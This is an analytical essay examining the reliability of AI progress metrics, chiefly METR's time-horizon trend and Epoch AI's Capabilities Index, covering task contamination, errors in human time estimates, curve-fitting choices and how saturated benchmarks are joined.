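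Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, raises the more serious possibility that models were trained on the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR used only part of HCAST, so Witkin checked METR's code to see which groups of similar tasks were in the time-horizon suite, and could confirm 35 of the 46 groups. Of those 35, eleven have public solutions, and another ten have public tasks but no public solutions. By that count, three-fifths of the confirmed groups carry some risk of contamination.

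The count measures exposure, not how much any score rose. Newer models, which train on more data, may have gained more from memorised answers than older ones, but Witkin does not measure this. As precautions, METR keeps part of the suite private and requires companies that run open-weight models for it to retain no data from the tests. It also has people review suspicious passes, but this would not catch a model that had learned the solution.

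### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin complains more broadly that the tasks are too unlike real work. Kwa and colleagues had already listed several differences. A program scores every task, which rules out most work where success depends on judgment. No other people or AI agents take part, resources are seldom limited, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The environment also changes only when the model changes it, whereas a programmer at a company may find that a colleague has changed the code overnight.

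Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task of a minute or longer. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are the most like real work.

METR had not commented on the essay when it was published, but it concedes much of the point on its time-horizon page. There, METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than economically valuable labour and says that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do everything a professional does in a day. It suggests comparing the model to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

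None of this shows how fast models improve on messy work. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. If the same holds outside the suite, measuring on clean tasks overstates the horizon but gives roughly the right doubling time.

Witkin rejects this defence, arguing that the errors differ between tasks. Contamination affects only some tasks. The people METR timed were often working outside their speciality, and specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, the true range of human times would be narrower than METR's, and the true doubling time longer. The argument is logically sound and identifies the kind of error that could change the slope, but it does not show that the error is large. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested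 how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler had no data, however, to test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks.

### Levels and slopes in other fields

METR's main evidence about work outside its suite is a July 2025 comparison of time horizons across several domains. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels. It expects horizons over all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single figure can describe what a model can do in general.

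Suppose models have a horizon of 60 minutes in software and 1.5 minutes in another field. The second field is behind by a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every seven months, the second reaches 60 minutes about three years later, and the ratio between the two never changes. If the second field doubles only every 14 months, it takes more than six years to reach 60 minutes, and by then software is much further ahead than at the start.

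When a suite begins to include tasks from the other field and only the levels differ, the extra tasks lower every model's horizon by about the same factor, as long as the two fields' shares stay fixed. A bridge run is enough to correct for this. When the slopes differ, no single correction works, because the doubling time depends on how much of each field the suite contains. METR's change of suite in January 2026 had this second effect, even though all the added tasks came from a collection it was already using.

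The comparison of domains is good evidence that exponential growth is not limited to METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence for any particular doubling time, because two exponential trends can diverge quickly. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every five months grows about four times as much as one that doubles every seven.

### The suite of November 2026

METR's next revision, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses both the shortage of long tasks and the tasks' cleanness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks with far longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended. Some of the new tasks require the kind of judgment that would matter for automating AI research.

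With longer tasks, the chart can go well beyond the previous suite's limit of 16 hours, but the drawback is the same as in January. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the position of the newest models depends heavily on how well experts can guess how long untimed tasks take.

The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. Treating these figures as successive measurements of the same rate would repeat the mistake of comparing 165 days with 131. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and diagnostics for the horizon estimates in their update. The most informative test of how the new tasks affect the slope is the one METR used in January, with the same old and new models on both suites.

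Models did much worse on the judgment-heavy tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored these considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

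These results show a difference in level but can't yet show a trend over time, because there are only a few such tasks and a move from one verbal category to another can't be converted into a number of doublings. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. A rise in the time horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't show whether the gap between those tasks and judgment-heavy work is closing or growing.

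In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside AI companies with the horizons predicted for the same models by extrapolating from METR's chart. According to Faisal's summary, the internal horizon at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. The predicted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived these predictions from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements of the models, and an error in that conversion would change both ratios.

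Even a gap that large could be a difference in level alone. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts, which would be a difference in slope. This is the most direct evidence that the trend on METR's tasks overstates the speed of progress on real work, though it covers only four months at one company. The mix of tasks may have changed there too. Employees are likely to give a new model harder problems once it handles their routine ones, so its success rate could stay flat while it improves on every kind of task.

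## When the time scale itself is uncertain

A trend in time horizons can bend even if the task suite never changes, because the vertical axis depends on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. Errors in these estimates can shift the whole trend line up or down, or change its slope.

### Constant and growing errors

If every human time were right, three hypothetical models released 14 months apart would have horizons of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours.

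| Model | Correct human times | Every human time doubled | Error that grows with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Middle | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Newest | 4 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 5.4 months |

Doubling every human time doubles every horizon but doesn't change the slope, though models then seem to reach each level seven months earlier than they did. In the last column, the recorded times are correct for 15-minute tasks, 1.5 times the true time for one-hour tasks and 2.25 times the true time for four-hour tasks. This makes growth look almost 30% faster than it is.

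More generally, suppose METR records a·t^γ for a task whose true human time is t. The logistic curve fits the same successes and failures equally well, but it gives a horizon of a·h^γ instead of h. On a logarithmic axis, a moves every point by the same distance, and γ multiplies the slope. In the table's last column, γ is about 1.29. The measurement term m therefore grows with release date, even though METR tests every model in the same way, because newer models have longer horizons and errors on long tasks affect them more.

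Errors in estimated task lengths distort a trend less when the trend covers a wider range of lengths. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would not affect the doubling time much. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the estimates are correct for the shortest tasks but rise to twice the true length for the longest, one of those doublings comes from the error, and a measured doubling time of seven months should be 7.6 months.

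Kwa adds an objection from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. The human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated, not measured, so a systematic error in the estimates could misstate how much progress accelerated in 2025. The best horizons rose from about one hour to almost five that year, which is only 2.3 doublings. If the five-hour tasks took half as long as METR thought, the true rise was 1.3 doublings, and the doubling time for the year was about nine months instead of five. Such an error could account for the apparent speed-up in 2025 while barely affecting the trend since 2019.

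### How well METR knows the human times

METR had to estimate the human time for 12% of the tasks in its original suite. Nguyen and Fithian put the share in the enlarged suite at 29%. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which could produce an error that grows with task length.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR by the statistician Alexander Barry, measures the noise in both timed human attempts and expert estimates of task length. Barry compared different people's times on the same task and found that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For expert estimates, the factor is about four. Averaging attempts widens this gap, since by Barry's noise model the average of four should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. The factor of four may also be too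 low for the hardest tasks, because Barry checked estimates only on tasks that somebody later completed.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice among reasonable conventions, which Kwa writes could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer, while timing top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would make them shorter. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. A survival analysis would include them, since a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours. Kwa thinks consistency matters more than which convention is chosen, which is right for the slope as long as the choice affects short and long tasks equally.

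In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. But the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because most of these changes shift all the models' horizons in the same direction. Even if the oldest models gained 28% from the failed attempts and the newest gained 47%, the difference between those gains would be only a fifth of a doubling.

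ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would look too shallow. Witkin's concern, that people were working outside their speciality, would have the opposite effect. The two biases could partly cancel, but checking this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

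### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Perfect timings would not solve the whole problem. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the enlarged suite with results from 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces:

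log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here p is the probability of success, α is the ability of the AI model, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f can level off but never decreases. All 26 models share the same f and β, so their results together determine one curve. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but these predicted no better than the logistic curve, probably because each spline had too little data.

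A second version is a full item response model. It gives each task its own difficulty, which is the value of f plus an offset for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. It also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. For 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

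To test the fits on unseen tasks, Nguyen and Fithian divided the suite's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions beat a logistic curve with a common β on all 12 measures of accuracy, and that curve beat METR's original method on 11. Much of the improvement comes from GPT-4-era models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For most individual models the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the curves nearly coincide.

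The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, for example, that each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty above 30 minutes but only a quarter of a unit in the flat stretch below that, and that AI ability grows by one unit every seven months. The horizon then goes from three minutes to 30 in less than six months, but takes another 23 months to reach five hours. The chart shows a burst and then a slowdown, even though ability grows at a constant rate.

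METR's published chart does not show such a burst, because its straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted ability scores, the α values from their item response model, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new horizons did. In effect, METR has been charting ability, with minutes and hours as labels. This makes the shape of the chart more credible but the labels less so, especially for GPT-4-era models. Some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The match does not independently confirm METR's doubling time, because Nguyen and Fithian scaled the ability scores to fit METR's horizons. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

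The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well across METR's software suite as a whole, but not on every kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa still has no explanation for this. On tasks like these, a time horizon means little even if the human times are accurate.

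The relationship could also change for tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed. They see no reason to expect the straight line to continue past that point, and fitting a straight line would not reveal whether the relationship became flatter or steeper. METR's November 2026 suite includes tasks well over that limit.

### Fitting a curve near the end of the suite

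Because the strongest models fail so few tasks, their horizons depend heavily on the curve that the analyst fits. The clearest example is a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Instead of simply finding the h and β that made the results most likely, METR's software had maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The second term is a regularisation penalty, commonly used to keep estimates from becoming extreme. Here it favoured a small β and so made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. For weak models the horizon tended to come out too short, which made the trend's slope too steep. METR fixed the mistake by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The January figures for Time Horizon 1.1 predate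 the fix.

Barry found that the logistic curve itself has a similar effect. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which even strong models occasionally fail. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts heavily against the fit, so the software flattens the curve to give such failures a higher probability. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

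Barry then tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve, including a common slope for all models, a ceiling of 99.5% on the success rate, and a simple rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, while older models' horizons generally changed less. The logistic curve with a common slope best predicted results on unseen task families.

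Noise in the human times also inflates the newest models' horizons. Many tasks probably rank among the longest because their recorded times are too high. When Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15% and older ones changed less. Barry also used a method called SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the data, measures how far the horizons move, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but did not substantially change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

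Changing the choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, which are long AI research problems. Leaving out the public tasks usually changed a model's 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of the RE-Bench tasks, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Contamination could explain this, but Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry concluded that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can matter near the long end of the suite.

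Most of Barry's variations lowered recent 50% horizons but left them inside METR's published intervals, which are very wide. Barry still considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

### Four growth shapes for the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) asked whether the results can show what kind of growth is taking place. Moss used a Bayesian item response model that estimates abilities, task difficulties and the growth trend together. In this model, tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. A ten-minute task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute task.

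Moss fitted four growth curves to results up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). One is a straight line, in which ability grows steadily and the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic and power-law curves bend upward on these data, and the fourth levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each level, with the 95% interval for the later date.

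| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years | Interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Moss warns that all these intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact.

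Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. Moss then added the older results, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. But the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted easily. Some of the kink may come from a change of tasks, because the combined data come from METR's two task suites.

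Moss and the METR staff disagreed more sharply about 80% horizons, which Moss argued were about ten times too long. A model may succeed 80% of the time on tasks of typical difficulty for their length but less often on a random task of that length, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss obtained 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Kwa answered that METR's curve already includes all tasks of a given length, including hard ones, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR had measured typical tasks.

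Barry's separate Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for the leading models that were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that errors in the estimated human times made Moss's figures so low. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that really takes five, the task enters Moss's model as an unusually hard one-hour task. Such errors make tasks of equal length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. Even the tenfold gap is mostly a difference in level, and moving from typical to random tasks delayed Moss's dates for reaching a 125-year horizon by only 10 to 20 months.

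### What the horizon trend can bear

The corrections for Claude Opus 4.6 matter much more for short trends because they make up a larger share of the total doublings. Its 12-hour horizon is 14.4 doublings above GPT-2's two seconds, but only 3.6 above the one hour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a year earlier.

| Correction to Opus 4.6 | Corrected horizon | Share of the rise lost since GPT-2 | Share lost since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
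|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative curve (35% reduction) | 7.8 hours | 4% | 17% |
| Noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 5% | 18% |
| No public tasks | 7.2 hours | 5% | 21% |
| Noise and no public tasks | 5.3 hours | 8% | 33% |

These shares are approximate because they leave out any change in the older models' horizons. The combined correction in the last row lengthens the doubling time since GPT-2, measured from end to end, by about 9%. Over the last year of the comparison, it lengthens the doubling time by almost half, from a little over three months to a little under five. That is still faster than the long-run trend, but the correction removes much of the apparent speed-up.

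A new model's rank is less certain than the trend. METR originally estimated just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa also sees little sense in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Time horizons at very high success rates also can't yet be measured directly. METR expects them to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. But both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, as Kwa notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

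Cotra questions whether human time still measures difficulty at all for tasks that take several weeks. People can usually divide a month-long software project into parts, so it may be more like a bundle of short tasks than one long one. An AI agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on much larger projects, although Cotra doubts that this would fully work. To the extent that it did, difficulty would again level off for the longest tasks, and the horizon could jump from weeks to years with little gain in ability. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring such tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, since adding people does not shorten work that has to happen in sequence.

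## When saturated benchmarks are replaced and joined

METR could extend its chart upwards by adding longer tasks, because the vertical axis still measured how long tasks take humans. A percentage score, however, can't go above 100%, so developers move to a harder test when models get close to the maximum. A chart of the best scores across both tests then falls back towards zero, even though no model has become worse.

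### Ceilings and floors

Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025 as MMLU scores were levelling off, kept only proposed questions that leading models had answered wrong, so scores were certain to start low. GPT-4o, which had scored 88.7% on MMLU, scored about 3% on the new exam, a difference due entirely to the test. By April 2026 the best score on the new exam was close to GPT-3's 2020 score on MMLU, but this doesn't mean that AI was only as capable as it had been in 2020.

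*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the same cycle in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. AI systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE within 18 months. In the paper's model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current systems.

Scores that Epoch AI collected on three mathematics benchmarks show how little progress a test registers outside that range. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and FrontierMath goes up to research-level problems.

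| Model | Release | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (high effort) | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3 (high effort) | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 scored near the top of GSM8K and near the bottom of Mock AIME, so neither test could show much of the progress over the next 15 months. Then o1-mini raised the best Mock AIME score in the table from 7% to 47% in three months. Part of that jump was real, since o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But even steady improvement looks sudden when models move past the bottom of a scale, where scores barely change. On FrontierMath, where both models are still near the bottom, o1-mini and the model that scored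 7% are tied at 1%.

Capability estimates also become less precise near the top of a benchmark. In the simple model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a score of 95% corresponds to 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows because the S-shaped curve linking capability to score flattens near the top. Its slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score. This product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an error in estimated capability about five times as large at 95% as at 50%.

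### A new test set that kept the trend

A series can sometimes continue after its test is replaced. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, again taking photographs from the website Flickr and paying people to check the labels.

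Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Switching from the old test set to the new one partway through a chart would have made that progress seem to disappear. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Anyone who ran the same models on both sets could therefore fit a straight line to convert scores between them and join the two series.

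The experiment also tested whether years of tuning models against the same photographs had made them better at that test set and not at recognising images. If so, the newest models' scores should have dropped the most on new photographs, but they dropped slightly less than those of older models. Recht and colleagues traced the drop to small differences in how they chose the photographs. When they used only the images whose labels people most readily agreed with, scores rose by about two points.

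ImageNet had two advantages over Humanity's Last Exam. The new photographs were not selected for being ones that models got wrong, and models' scores on both the old and new sets were well away from 0% and 100%.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks differ far more than the two ImageNet test sets, and no model has taken all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to join them anyway. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

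score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The formula resembles METR's curve for time horizons, but it treats a whole benchmark as one item and estimates the difficulty from the scores instead of from human time.

The slope shows how wide a range of capability a benchmark can measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) but about 35 on WeirdML (slope 0.08). Progress therefore looks much faster on ARC-AGI, and the formula corrects for this.

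A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily. Ho and colleagues still found a roughly straight line, with frontier models gaining 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The index's points come from a later rescaling, so they differ from these units.

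Using a single number for capability is a simplification, but it has some support in the data. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two covered different subjects. Progress over time inflates these correlations somewhat, because a 2019 model will rank below a 2025 model on almost any test. Ho and colleagues also found exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken.

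### Three models and two tests

Suppose developers release three models a year apart. The oldest has scores only on an old test, the newest has scores only on a new test, and the middle one has scores on both.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Newest | – | 73% |

The raw scores rise from 50% to 88%, then fall to 73%. To put the models on one scale, the analyst can set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Both choices are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. A model that scores p on the old test then has a capability of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for the oldest model and 2 for the middle one.

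Suppose the new test also has a slope of 1. The middle model's 27% puts it one unit below the new test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. The newest model's 73% puts it one unit above the difficulty, at 4. Each model is two units better than the last, so progress was steady.

The join depends on the middle model's 27% on the new test, because it is the only model that took both tests. Without that score, the new test's difficulty and the newest model's place on the scale would be undetermined. Even with it, one shared model isn't enough to determine both the difficulty and the slope of the new test.

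| Slope of the new test | Its difficulty | Newest model's capability | Gain in the second year | Oldest model's predicted score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.7% |

The same four scores are compatible with progress that, after a gain of 2 in the first year, doubled in speed, stayed constant or slowed by half. Running the oldest model on the new test would in principle show which happened. But its predicted scores in the three cases are all near zero, where a few lucky guesses can hide the difference between 0.7% and 5%.

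A model that scores near a test's ceiling is just as weak a link. If the middle model had scored 99% on the old test instead of 97%, its estimated capability would be 1.1 units higher, which is more than half a year's progress in this example. Going from 49% to 51% would add only 0.08 units. A good link is a model that scores in the middle range of both tests, so the tests have to overlap in difficulty as well as in the models that took them.

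In practice, the overlap between the sets of models tested on different benchmarks is patchy. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. When the scores leave a benchmark's slope uncertain, the index depends more on the starting assumption that most benchmarks have similar slopes.

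Data are scarcest for models from before 2023. Including them lowered the estimated pace to 0.42 units a year. It also made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 almost twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which many users would dispute. Ho and colleagues consider the early estimates especially unreliable, and Epoch AI leaves these models out of the index.

### Which scores enter the index

The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its highest score as of November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest possible score was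 57%, and Epoch AI counts GPT-5's 27% as about 47%. Without this correction, FrontierMath would seem harder than it is, and its scores would level off too early.

When Ho and colleagues relaxed the four-benchmark minimum, most estimates stayed about the same, but more of them were implausibly high or low. Epoch AI's current rule is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Four scores of 99% would show that a model is strong, but not how strong. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near the floor and ceiling.

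No finite capability produces a score of exactly 100% under the formula, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 99.9%. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 22 points above. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value matters. This version of the index uses Bayesian statistics, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* to give better-justified uncertainty estimates.

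Many models have several settings for how much they reason before answering. Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark, so the index describes the best a model can do at any setting. In Epoch AI's earlier data, which list the settings separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. That 4.4-point difference is more than a fifth of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

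Combining a model's best scores from different settings can also produce a better record than any one setting achieved. At high effort, o1-mini scored 47% on Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath. At medium effort, it scored 45% and 2%. Keeping the best of each gives 47% and 2%, which neither setting produced. Differences this small could be luck, and taking the maximum favors lucky scores. If four settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly by about three percentage points, the best score will be about three points too high on average. Near the middle of ARC-AGI's curve, three points correspond to about 0.6 index points.

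Such an error is small, but it could slightly steepen the trend if newer models have more settings than older ones. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent alternative, avoids this by treating each setting as a separate test-taker. Its chart therefore measures something different from the best result a user could get by choosing the setting.

### Does capability have equal units?

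Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index. In *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis challenged this and argued that neither the index nor METR's time horizon can show whether AI in general is speeding up.

A claim about acceleration compares the sizes of gains, so it needs a scale with equal units. Lewis argues that capability has no such scale. The index's units don't solve this problem, because their size depends on the logistic curve used to convert scores into units. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two, but another curve would give different sizes.

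Lewis similarly argues against treating a time horizon in hours as a direct measure of capability. The horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. On a linear scale, that increase is larger than all previous progress in AI, which is hard to believe. Taking logarithms avoids this result, but there is no evidence in the data that a logarithmic scale is correct either.

Ho and colleagues had already tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). Lewis accepts that a change like this would not change the broad results.

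A better reply is that many uses of the index don't need equal units. An analyst could stretch the top half of the scale, adjust every benchmark's curve to match, and still predict the same scores. A forecast of when models will reach 80% on some benchmark therefore doesn't depend on the units, as long as the analyst extrapolates a trend that fits on the chosen scale. The index can also help predict results elsewhere. Ho and colleagues related it to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and got an R² of 0.85.

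This reply answers the objection for forecasts of particular outcomes, but not for the claim that capability itself is accelerating. For broad questions, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad choice, because the value of money or jobs is easier to interpret than the value of an index point.

### One curve shape for every benchmark

Even someone who accepts the logistic curve as a convention has to apply it to every benchmark. Suppose AI progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Scores would keep rising quickly, and progress could look steady. The formula can detect this by giving the newer benchmarks steeper slopes, but only because it assumes that all the curves have the same shape once shifted and stretched. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should share a shape. Without that assumption,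 the scores support a ranking of the models but not the distances between them.

The straight-line check by Ho and colleagues changes the shape for all benchmarks at once, so it doesn't address this objection. Two of their other results are relevant. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81, so a common shape can't be badly wrong across the range those scores cover. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median pace was 0.54 units a year and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so a few oddly shaped curves can't be producing the upward trend.

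Overlap between tests also reduces the error from assuming the wrong curve between capability and score. If several models score in the middle range of two tests, their results can be used to compare gains on the two tests directly. The assumed curve matters most where only one test separates the models, which is often the case at the frontier.

It is still uncertain how much the curves' shapes would have to differ to create a false bend. Lewis suggests finding out by simulation. If slight differences can produce a large acceleration in the index, it is a poor guide to changes in speed. The objection is much weaker if only extreme differences can do this and the actual scores rule them out.

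### Benchmarks aimed at current models

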